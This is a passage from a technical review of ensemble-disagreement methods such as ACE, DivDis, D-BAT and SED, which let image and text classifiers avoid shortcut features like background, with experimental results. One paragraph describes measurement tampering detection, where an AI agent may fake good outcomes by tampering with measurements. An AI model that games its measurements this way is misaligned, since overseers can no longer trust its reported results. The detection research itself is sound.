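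ACE's loss is proper at any disagreement rate, as long as the user's lower bound does not exceed the true rate. Suppose a pool has 1,000 inputs and the hypotheses differ on 100 of them. With a bound of 0.05, ACE selects 50 inputs. These can all be inputs on which two correct heads differ, in which case their loss is zero. With a bound of 0.5, ACE must select 500 inputs. The correct heads agree on at least 400 of these, and training pushes one of the heads towards a wrong answer on each.

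Being proper is a weak guarantee, though. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training with no disagreement term is also proper, because correct hypotheses fit the source labels perfectly. Many incorrect hypotheses also fit them perfectly, so a bound near zero is safe but nearly useless. Raising the bound rules out more incorrect pairs but makes it more likely to exceed the true rate.

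The bound must also hold separately for each direction of disagreement. In the CelebA pools, these are blond men and dark-haired women, and one kind is 49 times as common as the other. At a total rate of 0.5, the rarer kind makes up only 1% of the pool. Even a total bound of 0.1 is then too high if split evenly, because it requires 5% of each kind. For unbalanced datasets, Daniels and colleagues therefore select the most likely disagreements of either kind from one combined list. This version did better on the unbalanced datasets and worse on the balanced ones, so the user needs to know roughly how balanced the two kinds are, as well as their total rate.

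Training in batches adds another difficulty, which doesn't arise in the proof because it covers the whole pool at once. In the image experiments, each batch contained 64 pool inputs. If the true rate is 0.1, split evenly, and the user sets the bound to exactly 0.1, ACE selects three inputs of each kind from every batch. But about 37% of random batches contain fewer than three inputs of a given kind. A bound that is correct for the pool is therefore too high for many batches, which is a reason to set it below one's best estimate of the rate.

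### ACE at rates from 0.1 to 1

Daniels and colleagues compared the three methods on six datasets with complete correlation. Three were simple and balanced: points on a plane, digits paired with clothing, and digits paired with vehicles. The other three were Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a language task in which negation words predict that one sentence contradicts another. For each dataset they built pools with disagreement rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They ran ACE with a bound of 0.1 and again with 0.5. They scored how well the two heads together recovered the intended and unintended hypotheses, using test labels to match each head to a hypothesis.

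At a rate of 0.1, ACE with a bound of 0.1 beat every other method, but it did worse as the rate rose. ACE with a bound of 0.5 did best at rates of 0.5 and above and poorly at lower rates, where its bound exceeded the true rate. DivDis peaked at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as in Benoit and colleagues' experiments. D-BAT's typical accuracy was low at every rate, probably because several of the datasets lack one clearly simpler feature for its first model to learn.

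ACE therefore moves the sensitivity from the loss to a setting that the user controls. This helps because a bound is easier to change than a pool, but neither of the two settings worked well throughout. Gradually raising the bound during training reduced this problem by substantially improving the 0.5 setting at low rates. In worst-group accuracy on the three realistic datasets, the 0.5 setting roughly matched or beat every other method across the rates. Overestimating the rate seems to harm worst-group accuracy less than the combined scores, which also count how well the ensemble recovers the unintended hypothesis.

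Underestimating the disagreement rate can also reduce accuracy. Daniels and colleagues also ran the methods on the original Waterbirds data, where the source set includes a few waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The usual Waterbirds pool has a disagreement rate close to 0.5, so bounds of 0.1 and 0.5 are both reasonable. Worst-group accuracy was 70.9% with a bound of 0.5, 53.9% with a bound of 0.1, and 51.1% with ordinary training. The last two results varied by more than 10 points between runs, so a bound of 0.1 gave no clear benefit over ordinary training.

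### Estimating the rate without labels

Daniels and colleagues propose finding the rate by trial. ACE's pool loss is an average over the selected inputs, so it should stay about the same as the bound rises, until the bound passes the true rate. After that, ACE has to select inputs on which the hypotheses agree, and the loss on held-out data should increase. The user trains ACE with many bounds and keeps the highest one whose loss is still low.

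The loss was a very strong signal of the true rate on the two artificial image datasets and a moderately strong one on Waterbirds and CelebA. But using it requires a cutoff for what counts as "still low", and Daniels and colleagues chose theirs after looking at the true rates and the test accuracy, which a real user wouldn't have. They call the choice ad hoc and describe it in two ways, as the 20th percentile of the loss and as 20% of its range, which can select different bounds. They did not test the cutoff on datasets other than those used to choose it. The experiments support the claim that the loss contains information about the rate, but they don't yet show that a user could estimate the rate from it.

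The estimate can also go wrong in ways that a better cutoff wouldn't fix. If the heads can disagree by using an irrelevant property of the pool photographs, such as blur, the loss can stay low even at rates well above the true one. Held-out pool photographs share the blur, so they wouldn't reveal the mistake. An estimate of 0.5 might also be correct for the animal and background classifiers even though a third hypothesis, such as the date-stamp classifier, matches one of them on the whole pool.

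Even so, held-out loss is more useful with ACE than with the older methods. It correlated almost perfectly with test accuracy for ACE, but for DivDis and D-BAT the correlation was strong only when the pool already had the rate the method assumes. Lee and colleagues had suggested tuning DivDis on held-out source data alone, because source accuracy and worst-group accuracy rose together on the original Waterbirds data. When background and label are completely correlated, however, a background classifier also scores perfectly on held-out source data, and Daniels and colleagues found almost no relationship between DivDis's loss on that data and its test error.

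Related work from 2025 and 2026 mostly addresses neighboring problems. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) uses a mutual-information loss like DivDis's to find outliers in unlabeled data, treating inputs on which the heads disagree as likely outliers. A hyperparameter sets the strength of that loss, so the user still has to choose how much disagreement to encourage. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) defines a set of plausible target distributions, rather than assuming a single one, and trains one classifier to do as well as possible on the worst of them. With very few unlabeled target inputs, this improved target accuracy over ordinary training by 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on CelebA, but by only 6.6% on a colored-digit task. A disagreement-based method could perhaps handle an unknown rate of disagreement similarly, by preparing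 for a range of rates. The user would then have to choose the range, and the method would not protect against rates outside it.

A theoretical result suggests how the number of examples needed might grow as the rate falls. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) considers labeled data from several environments in which a misleading feature relates to the label in different ways. Under the paper's assumptions, the estimation error contains the factor $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ measures how much the environments differ. Halving $\gamma$ then takes about four times as many examples to reach the same error, and the number needed grows without limit as $\gamma$ goes to zero. It is unclear whether unlabeled pools follow a similar law. Daniels and colleagues leave the expected error of ACE to future work, and the lowest rate in their sweep was 0.1, which is still one separating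 input in ten.

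## Must the unlabeled inputs come from the deployment setting?

The unlabeled pool can come from outside the deployment setting, but then someone usually has to know in advance which features it should separate. A pool from the deployment setting reduces the need for that knowledge.

A pool *breaks the correlation* if it contains inputs on which the intended and unintended hypotheses differ. This is a separate property from *resembling deployment*, which means that the pool's inputs look like those the system will receive. Suppose tourists will use the cow and camel classifier on their phone photographs, some of them taken on beaches. Phone photographs of cows in meadows and camels in deserts resemble deployment but don't break the correlation, because each animal appears on its usual background. Paintings of cows on sand and camels on grass do break it, even if no tourist ever submits a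 painting. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) lists the two properties as separate requirements for artificial pool images.

It isn't enough for the unlabeled inputs to resemble the deployment inputs. In the digit-and-photograph tests by Benoit and colleagues, the pools and test images had the same kinds of content, yet accuracy still depended on the disagreement rate. But if the correlation breaks in deployment, a large enough sample of deployment inputs will include cases where it breaks, so whoever collects them doesn't have to know that the background is the misleading feature, as someone collecting paintings would.

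The D-BAT paper is inconsistent about whether the unlabeled pool must come from the deployment setting. In their introduction, Pagliardini and colleagues define out-of-distribution data as the data on which the model will be tested, and call its distribution "not known during training". Their formal setup then assumes access to unlabeled samples from that distribution. They say in an appendix that the pool can differ from the data the model will face.

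Each position fits one of the paper's two theoretical arguments. The limit on the first model's error applies to the distribution the pool came from, so it covers deployment only if that is the deployment distribution. The two-feature theorem requires only that the pool contain the features in new combinations.

### D-BAT with pools from elsewhere

Pagliardini and colleagues tested both kinds of pool in 2022. On five tasks they trained D-BAT once with unlabeled inputs from the test distribution and once with a substitute pool:

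- **Colored MNIST.** In the source data each digit has its own color, and in the test data the colors are random. For the substitute, the researchers removed the digits 5 to 9 from the task and used them, randomly colored, as the pool.
- **MNIST/Fashion.** Each source image joins a zero or a one to a coat or a dress, and either half predicts the label. In the test data only the clothing does. The substitute pool joins zeros and ones to other kinds of clothing.
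- **MNIST/CIFAR.** This is the earlier digit-and-photograph task, with cars and trucks. The substitute pool joins zeros and ones to other CIFAR-10 categories, such as frogs and cats.
- **Camelyon17.** The task is to detect cancer in medical images, and the source, validation and test images come from different hospitals. The substitute pool consists of unlabeled images from the validation hospital.
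- **Office-Home.** The task is to recognize 65 kinds of object. The source data are product pictures and clip art, the test data are real-world photographs, and the substitute pool is artwork.

The table shows the test accuracy of whichever of the two ensemble members did better on validation data. Where ordinary training has two figures, the second comes from the runs with a substitute pool.

| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, pool from test distribution | D-BAT, substitute pool |
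|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 12.3% / 27.1% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| MNIST/Fashion | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| MNIST/CIFAR | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Office-Home | 50.4% / 51.7% | 51.1% | 51.7% |

Substitute pools helped on four of the five tasks. With them, D-BAT achieved 86% of the improvement it got with a pool from the test distribution on MNIST/Fashion, about two thirds on Camelyon17, and only about one third on MNIST/CIFAR.

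Pictures of sevens can help a model that only has to recognize the digits 0 to 4. Suppose every 1 in the source data is pink. The first model then labels a pink seven "1" because of its color. The second model must give a different answer, so it can't rely on color in the same way. No label for this image is correct, because "7" isn't among the possible answers, but the image still distinguishes a color classifier from a shape classifier whenever the two give different outputs.

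Removing five digits made the task easier, so the two Colored MNIST results are not directly comparable. Random guessing scores about 10% with ten classes and 20% with five. If we rescale accuracy so that guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100, the results are 89 and 88, so the substitute pool still did almost as well.

D-BAT shows no clear gain on Office-Home with either pool. Ordinary training uses no pool, yet its accuracy differs by 1.3 points between the two sets of runs, which is more than D-BAT gained with either pool. With its two members averaged, D-BAT led by 0.6 to 0.7 points, which is also small. Office-Home has no known shortcut that artwork would expose, so these results are weak evidence on whether a pool must resemble deployment.

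### What the designers still had to know

In the three artificial tasks, the researchers knew which feature was misleading and built the substitute pools around it. For the MNIST/Fashion pool, they changed only the clothing. Every image still contained a zero or a one, so the first model's rule gave an answer that the second model's answer could differ from.

The experiments also used labeled data from outside the source distribution. For the artificial tasks, the misleading feature was random in both the validation and test data. The Office-Home validation images came from the same real-world domain as the test images. The experiments used these labels to choose the better ensemble member and the training settings. A team with such labels would already have examples that separate the two hypotheses.

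The best evidence for a pool that nobody designed around a particular feature comes from Camelyon17, whose images differ because they come from different hospitals. Lee and colleagues also used unlabeled images from the validation hospital, although they generally describe their pool as data from the test distribution. DivDis reached 90.4% on the test hospital, and the best of the other methods they listed reached 86.7%. So both DivDis and D-BAT did well with unlabeled images from a hospital other than the test hospital.

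However, Pagliardini and colleagues chose D-BAT's settings and its better member using labeled images from that same validation hospital. The best setting also gave disagreement a weight $\alpha$ of only $10^{-6}$. By their formula, one pool image can then push the second model's log-odds at most a millionth as hard as a confidently misclassified source image does. Such a small push seems unlikely to raise accuracy by 8.5 points. The results are averages over only three runs, and part of the gain may have come from something other than disagreement.

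### A newer test on ImageNet

Rubinstein and colleagues compared pools of unlabeled inputs at a much larger scale in 2024. They trained five-member ensembles on ImageNet, using their own versions of D-BAT and DivDis that adjusted only the last two layers of a pretrained network. The pool was either ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects, or ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because standard networks misclassify them. They tested each ensemble on both collections and on digitally corrupted photographs.

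D-BAT's accuracy on ImageNet-R rounded to 45.2% whether or not ImageNet-R was its pool of unlabeled inputs. DivDis did worse with the matching pool, scoring 41.8% on ImageNet-R after training to disagree on ImageNet-R itself, compared with 45.2% after training to disagree on ImageNet-A.

Disagreement training had little effect here, so this result doesn't show that a mismatched pool is harmless. On lightly corrupted photographs, D-BAT's five members gave an average of 1.04 different answers per image, while an ordinary ensemble gave 1.09. An ensemble of ordinarily trained models with varied settings scored 46.5% on ImageNet-R, higher than D-BAT or DivDis with either pool. We also don't know which misleading features, if any, the two pools separate from the intended ones.

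The lower DivDis score does suggest a drawback to using a matching pool. If most of the plausible hypotheses agree on most test images, training the members to differ on those images will make some members wrong. Pagliardini and colleagues give a similar reason for preferring a small $\alpha$ when the pool is close to the source data.

### Disagreeing by recognizing the pool

If the pool is very different from the source data, members can more easily learn to distinguish pool inputs from source inputs and disagree only on the pool inputs, a shortcut that Pagliardini and colleagues warn of.

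The substitute pool for MNIST/CIFAR shows why the shortcut is attractive. Suppose the first model uses only the digit and is certain of its answers, and the pool pairs digits with frogs and cats at random. Three possible second models all fit the source labels perfectly:

| Second model | Output on a pool image | Average D-BAT penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the digit | Same as the first model | Unlimited as its confidence grows |
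| Uses the photograph | Unrelated to the digit, so 50% for each class is best | 0.69 |
| Uses the digit, but reverses its answer on animals | Opposite of the first model | 0 |

D-BAT is supposed to find the model that uses the photograph, but the model that recognizes animals has a lower loss. A frog doesn't indicate whether the digit beside it is a zero or a one, so a model that uses only the photograph can't disagree with the first model on every input. Whether training finds the photograph model therefore depends on which rule the network learns more easily.

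The pool from the test distribution makes this shortcut much harder. It contains only cars and trucks, and about half of its images pair digits and vehicles the same way as the source data. No general property distinguishes those images from source images, so a network would have to memorize them individually. The shortcut could explain much of the drop from 73.3% to 58.0% with the substitute pool, since animals are easy to tell from vehicles. It would also fit the smaller drop on MNIST/Fashion, because other clothes look more like coats and dresses than animals look like vehicles. But these comparisons don't isolate the shortcut from other effects of changing the pool.

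Pagliardini and colleagues used a smaller $\alpha$ for larger networks partly because of this shortcut. A smaller $\alpha$ weakens the pressure to take the shortcut, but also the pressure to learn a new feature. It doesn't change the order in the table, because every penalty shrinks by the same factor.

Held-out data don't expose the shortcut either, because the animal-recognizing model still fits the source labels and still disagrees with the first model on pool images. Daniels and colleagues found that choosing D-BAT models by validation loss, which includes the disagreement term, gave extremely poor results on the original Waterbirds data, and they suspect that D-BAT can overfit to that term. Choosing models by accuracy on held-out source data worked better there.

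Whether members can recognize the pool depends on how closely it resembles the source data, not on how closely it resembles the deployment inputs. If tourists' photographs are all blurred and the source photographs are all sharp, a pool of tourists' photographs matches deployment, but a member can still use the earlier trick of classifying by background and reversing that rule on blurred images. If the pool and the deployment inputs contain only cows on sand and camels on grass, the reversed rule gives the right answers in deployment. If they contain all four combinations of animal and background equally often, it is wrong on every cow on grass and every camel on sand, which is half the photographs.

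Daniels and colleagues faced a similar conflict when they applied ACE to *measurement tampering detection*. In this task, a model must tell whether an AI agent achieved a good outcome or only tampered with the measurements to make it look good. The source data are easier examples with trustworthy measurements, and the pool contains harder examples where tampering is possible. The pool comes from the setting of interest, but every example in it differs from the source data in difficulty. Daniels and colleagues warn that this difference could make the heads disagree even where the intended and unintended hypotheses agree. ACE still did better than DivDis, though a method for finding evidence of tampering did best.

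### Making the source data and the pool look alike

Daniels and colleagues suggest penalizing differences between a network's representations of the two datasets. This remedy comes from *domain adaptation*, a family of methods for adapting a model from labeled source data to an unlabeled target setting. Some of these methods compare feature averages or correlations, while others train a second network to tell the datasets apart and train the main network to make that harder. If the representation no longer encodes blur, the heads' disagreement can't depend on it.

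However, such a penalty can also remove the difference that makes the pool useful. Let $C$ again be the background and $S$ the animal. Suppose the source data contain cows on grass and camels on sand equally often, and the pool contains cows on sand and camels on grass equally often. Then:

| Quantity | Source data | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average of $C$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of $S$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
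| Covariance of $C$ and $S$ | +0.25 | −0.25 |

A penalty that compares only the averages of these two features would not push the network to drop either one, but a penalty that compares their covariance would, because the correlation between them differs across the two datasets. The network can avoid that penalty by keeping only the background or only the animal, since each feature alone has the same distribution in both datasets. Simplicity bias would favor keeping the background. In DivDis and ACE, the heads share one network, so no head could then use the animal.

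Pagliardini and colleagues similarly point out that a Colored MNIST classifier that uses color instead of shape already treats the source and target data alike. Making a representation independent of the dataset therefore doesn't ensure that it contains the right feature.

The remedy would have to remove incidental differences such as blur while preserving new combinations of the important features. That again requires some idea of which differences are incidental. Daniels and colleagues leave combining ACE with domain adaptation to future work. On Camelyon17, Lee and colleagues list two alignment methods that don't use disagreement, DANN at 68.4% and CORAL at 77.9%, both well below DivDis. Alignment alone therefore did much worse than disagreement on that task, but these results don't show whether adding alignment to a disagreement-based ensemble would help.

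## What can be achieved with the training inputs alone?

Several methods use only the labeled source data. Training their members to disagree on source photographs would not help, because the animal and background classifiers give the same answer on all of them. These methods therefore make the members differ by other means, such as random starting weights, gradients, hard training examples or the networks' internal features.

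### Different random seeds

The simplest approach is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights. Such an ensemble did far worse than DivDis in the comparison by Lee and colleagues on the completely correlated version of Waterbirds. Their comparison also included a gradient-based method that Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*:

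| Method | Unlabeled pool | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | No | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, better member selected with target labels | No | 36.0% |
| Gradient diversity | No | 33.4% |
| DivDis | Yes | 82.4% |

Selecting the better member of the ordinary ensemble gained 1.2 points, which is about as large as the uncertainty in either figure. Only DivDis had a pool, which probably explains most of its lead.

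Training more members from different seeds doesn't solve the problem. Teney and colleagues made collages of four small images, each of which predicted the label perfectly in the source data. They trained 32 ordinary networks on the collages and repeated the experiment five times. All 160 networks relied on the handwritten digit and ignored the other three images.

Lee and colleagues saw a different pattern in a synthetic task with three predictive features. Independently trained networks each used a roughly equal mix of all three, so none relied on a single feature, but they still learned much the same function.

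### Different gradients at the same inputs

Two classifiers can give the same answer for a photograph but respond differently to small changes in it. A classifier's *input gradient* measures this response by listing how much the output would change if each input value rose slightly. Teney and colleagues train classifiers to fit the same labels with different gradients.

Their method first turns each source input into a representation $h$, which can be the raw pixels or the output of a shared network. Several small classifiers $g_1, \dots, g_n$ then predict the label from $h$. For each pair, the method takes the gradients of the two classifiers' highest-scoring outputs and computes their dot product:

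$$\delta_{ij}(h) = \nabla_h g_i^\star(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_j^\star(h)$$

This number is large when both classifiers respond strongly to the same changes, and zero when their gradients are perpendicular. Training minimizes

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_S(g_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_k \delta_{ij}(h^k)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_S(g_i)$ is a classifier's error on the source data, $h^k$ is the representation of source example $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

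Suppose two numbers describe each photograph. The background $b$ is −1 for grass and 1 for sand, and the animal $a$ is −1 for a cow and 1 for a camel. One classifier uses $b$ as its score for "camel" and another uses $a$. Both are right on cows on grass, $(-1,-1)$, and camels on sand, $(1,1)$. Their gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so the dot product is 0. Two copies of the background classifier would have a dot product of 1. The penalty therefore favors one classifier of each kind, even though their outputs on the source data are identical.

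To see why this affects unseen photographs, consider an approximation that holds near a training point $h^{\text{tr}}$:

$$g_i(h) \approx g_i(h^{\text{tr}}) + (h - h^{\text{tr}}) \cdot \nabla_h g_i(h^{\text{tr}})$$

The source labels fix the first term for every classifier, while the penalty makes the second term differ. Moving from a cow on grass to a cow on sand raises $b$ by 2 and leaves $a$ unchanged, so the background classifier's score rises from −1 to 1 while the animal classifier's stays at −1. The two classifiers disagree about a cow on sand, although training never used such a photograph.

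Each collage in the experiment contained a handwritten digit, a digit from a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. Teney and colleagues randomized three of these images at a time to test whether any member of the ensemble had learned to use the fourth. The table gives the best member's accuracy on each test. The first row gives the accuracy of the same kind of network when only the tested image predicts the label during training.

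| Models | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one predictive image | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 with different seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 with the gradient penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 with the gradient penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 with the gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

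This is good evidence that a method can find perfectly correlated features without a pool. However, the collages were only 16 by 16 pixels. Lee and colleagues reimplemented the method and got similar results at that size. At 32 by 32 pixels, though, the best of 16 models scored only 49.6% on house numbers, 52.0% on clothing and 49.7% on vehicles. DivDis, with four heads and a pool in which the four images were uncorrelated, scored 73.0%, 69.2% and 52.7% on the larger collages. The gradient method also failed on the small collages when its members shared most of their weights.

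Pagliardini and colleagues object that two classifiers' gradients can be perpendicular even when they encode the same information. For example, one classifier might recognize a digit from its top half and another from its bottom half. Their gradients involve different pixels, so the dot product is zero, but both classifiers rely on the same digit. The researchers also tested the gradient penalty with two classifiers on images that joined two handwritten digits, and found that it either reduced accuracy on the source task or barely increased use of the harder digit. They acknowledge that more classifiers might help.

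Teney and colleagues ran into the same problem when they trained models one after another. Each new model used another pixel of the handwritten digit and never moved to a different image. Training all the models together worked better. The problem may also explain the failure on larger collages, where each digit covers 256 pixels instead of 64, so the models have more ways to use different parts of it.

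The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. In one task, the training photos show activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and the test photos show the same activities elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. With 64 models, the gradient penalty raised the best model's accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%, but two simpler penalties that don't compare models reached 67.0%. The researchers also used the test photos to choose the strength of every penalty.

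Teney and colleagues argue that generalizing to a new distribution always requires information beyond the source data, and that their method postpones the need for it until someone chooses a model. A designer can train without photographs of cows on sand, but afterwards needs some way to identify the classifier that relies on the animal.

### Disagreeing on the hardest training examples

Rubinstein and colleagues designed Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED) for datasets such as ImageNet, where a suitable pool is hard to define. It applies D-BAT's agreement penalty to the source data, mostly to examples that the ensemble finds hard. Each example $n$ in a training batch gets the weight

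$$\alpha_n = \frac{L_n}{\bar{L}^2}$$

where $L_n$ is the loss of the ensemble's averaged prediction on that example, and $\bar{L}$ is the average of these losses over the batch. If the batch average is 0.5, an example with a loss of 2 gets a weight of 8, and one with a loss of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.4. Early in training, when losses are high for almost everything, the weights are smaller. With a batch average of 5, an example four times as hard as average gets a weight of only 0.8.

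To save computation, SED penalizes agreement between only one random pair of members in each batch and trains only the last two layers of a pretrained network. With five members, a pass through the training data took 53 seconds, compared with 585 seconds when every pair was included.

The table shows accuracy on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A and the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R. Each ensemble averages its members' predictions.

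| Models | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 37.9% | 44.7% |
| 5 with varied training settings | 39.9% | 46.5% |
| 5 with D-BAT, using ImageNet-R as the pool | 37.8% | 45.2% |
| 5 with SED | 43.0% | 48.7% |
| 50 with varied training settings | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| 50 with SED | 50.6% | 53.8% |

SED clearly improved the averaged predictions, but its best member was only about as good as the best member of other ensembles. This suggests that its members' errors canceled out better, not that one member learned a much better hypothesis.

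The random pairing is a shortcut, but it also seems to improve SED's results. When Rubinstein and colleagues included every pair in each batch, five-member SED scored 37.6% on ImageNet-A and 44.9% on ImageNet-R, about the same as a single model. They also noticed that random pairing sometimes produced diversity without any disagreement penalty. Disagreement on hard examples may therefore explain only part of SED's gain.

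Rubinstein and colleagues also used disagreement to detect unfamiliar images. Their score takes the highest probability any member gives to each class and averages these over the classes, so it rises when members confidently choose different classes. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a familiar one, where 0.5 is random guessing. SED reached 0.977 on iNaturalist and 0.941 on OpenImages, two collections of images from outside ImageNet's categories. A single model's confidence gave 0.958 and 0.909. D-BAT with a pool, using the same disagreement score, nearly matched SED at 0.971 and 0.939.

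Better detection reduced classification accuracy. The SED ensemble used for those two collections classified 82.9% of ordinary ImageNet validation photographs correctly, compared with 85.4% for a single model. The ensemble that best detected digitally corrupted photographs reached an AUROC of 0.681 on light corruption and 0.894 on heavy corruption. But it classified only 1.0% of ordinary photographs correctly, because its five members gave five different answers for almost every photograph, familiar or not.

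### Can hard examples reveal a perfectly correlated feature?

Hard examples can help if the source data already contain exceptions to the correlation. In the original Waterbirds data, 240 of the 4,795 source photographs show a bird on the unusual background. A background classifier gets these wrong, so SED gives them large weights. Four-member SED with averaged predictions reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.6% on this dataset. Ordinary training reached 72.0%, and D-BAT and DivDis, both with a pool, each reached 78.3%. DivDis still had the best individual member, at 87.2%.

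Under complete correlation, the animal and the background indicate the same label in every training photograph. Fog may make a photograph of a cow on grass hard to classify, but a classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background should both answer "cow". If SED makes two members disagree on that photograph, at least one must be wrong, and the disagreement does not push either member toward using the animal.

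The problem remains even if every source photograph is easy. If each has a loss of 0.01, each gets a weight of $0.01/0.01^2 = 100$. The penalty therefore grows as the members fit the data better. It also acts on photographs where the two hypotheses agree, as D-BAT's penalty does when the pool repeats the source data.

A close-up of a cow might show so little grass that a background classifier can't predict the label confidently. Such a photograph favors the animal classifier, but the ordinary source loss already rewards that classifier for labeling it correctly. The photograph helps because its background doesn't predict the label well, which means the correlation between background and label isn't quite complete.

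Other methods that learn from mistakes have the same limitation. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that two methods that give more weight to examples a biased model gets wrong have no errors to learn from when that model gets every source example right. In *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* (2026), Leng, Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for FeAT, which repeatedly trains a network on examples it has misclassified while preserving what it has already learned. If the first round of training makes the loss small enough, FeAT learns no features beyond those that ordinary training finds.

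### Learning richer features

Leng and colleagues' alternative, DOREEN, rewards differences between the networks' internal features instead of their answers. A feature here is a function that turns an input into a number, such as how green a photograph is. DOREEN trains several networks together on the source labels, measures how similar their features' values are across a sample of source inputs, and rewards variety. For two features with similarity $s$, the measure of variety is

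$$\det \begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2$$

which is 0 for identical features and approaches 1 as their similarity approaches 0. After training, DOREEN combines the features of all the networks, and a second stage learns a classifier that uses them.

DOREEN can work under complete correlation because features may still vary among examples with the same label. Greenness and neck length might both separate cows from camels perfectly, but the greenest photographs may not show the cows with the shortest necks. DOREEN can therefore distinguish the two features without a photograph of a cow on sand. But if both features took only the values 0 and 1 and always equaled the label, they would be identical in the source data, and DOREEN would treat one as a duplicate of the other.

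Leng and colleagues tested DOREEN on colored digits with an extreme correlation between color and label. Their second stage used V-REx, which penalizes differences in error between labeled environments. Accuracy was 49.0% with features from ordinary training, 49.7% with FeAT, 51.9% with Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty and 56.7% with DOREEN, all modest results for a two-class task. With an ordinary second stage, DOREEN reached only 18.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary training, because the classifier still relied mainly on color. Richer features therefore help only with other information about which ones to trust. V-REx gets this information from environments where the misleading feature's relation to the label varies, so someone must have collected such environments.

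*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports mixed results at larger scales. The spectral method that succeeded on the digit-and-photograph task did not improve on seed-only ensembles at those scales. Penalizing similarity between networks' internal representations beat seed-only ensembles by a substantial margin on images, but no version tested in the thesis did so in language modeling.

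Another approach changes which functions are easy for a network to learn. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learn new *activation functions*, the curves that a network's units apply to their inputs. An inner loop trains a network with a fixed curve, and an outer loop adjusts the curve so that newly initialized networks do better on validation data. Different learned curves steered networks towards different image features. But if the validation data contain only cows on grass and camels on sand, a curve that favors the background can score as well as one that favors the animal.

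Favoring complex features doesn't always help. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) adjusted the simplicity bias of CLIP models, which had learned from images and captions, while fine-tuning them for new tasks. A stronger bias towards simplicity improved accuracy on both familiar and shifted data. On wildlife photographs, the average relative improvement ranged from 4.8% to 9.9% across three models.

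### What replaces foreseen inputs

Each method replaces knowledge of particular inputs with an assumption about the data or the training process:

| Method | Source of diversity | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-only ensemble | Random starting weights | Some training runs find the intended feature by chance |
| Gradient penalty | Gradients at source inputs | Using different input values usually means using different features |
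| SED | Hard source examples | Some source examples already break the correlation |
| DOREEN | Internal features | The features vary separately among examples with the same label |
| Learned activation functions | A changed learning bias | The validation data favor a bias that suits the intended feature |

These assumptions can cover cases that a pool misses. In the earlier date-stamp example, the stamp and the desert always appeared together in the source and pool photographs. But the stamp occupies its own corner of the photograph, so a gradient penalty could in principle produce one classifier that uses the stamp and another that uses the sand. Accuracy on held-out source data can't show whether the classifiers differ in this way.

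## Can perturbed or generated inputs replace collected ones?

A team without a suitable pool of images can try to make one by altering its source photographs or by training an image generator on them. In experiments, generated images led some ensemble members to stop relying on a perfectly correlated feature. Real images had this effect more often, and the researchers still used real images to tune the method.

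### Small changes to training images

In an appendix, Pagliardini and colleagues describe a cheap way to make a pool for D-BAT. They start from a source input $x$ and search nearby for a change $\delta$ that makes two models agree as little as possible:

$$\delta^\star \in \underset{\|\delta\| \le \rho}{\arg\min} \; A_{x+\delta}(h_1, h_2)$$

Here $A$ is D-BAT's usual agreement penalty, and $\rho$ limits the size of the change $\delta$. The search takes several gradient steps, keeping $\delta$ within this limit. The altered input $x + \delta^\star$ then serves as a pool input.

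Altered inputs worked for points on a plane, where either a vertical line or a more complicated boundary could separate the two classes. The first model learned the vertical line, and the second, with altered points as the pool, learned the complicated boundary.

According to Pagliardini and colleagues, the search doesn't work for deep networks with complex, high-dimensional inputs such as images. These networks are so sensitive to tiny changes that the search can nearly always find one that makes two models disagree. Suppose both models classify animals by the background. Faint noise might make one of them output "camel" for a photograph that still shows a cow on grass. The agreement penalty is then already close to zero, so it doesn't push the second model to use the animal instead.

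A small change to every value in an input can move a linear classifier's score further when the input has more values. If the classifier's weights have an average size of 0.01, changing every value by 0.01 can move the score by 0.0001 times the number of values. That is 0.0002 for an input with two values but about 15 for a 224 by 224 pixel color photograph, which is enough to reverse a confident answer.

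In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) classified satellite images with spiking neural networks, whose units communicate through brief pulses. They attached five heads to each frozen network and trained the heads to disagree on blurred training images. They chose blur because it made independently trained networks especially uncertain but preserved the coarse layout of a scene.

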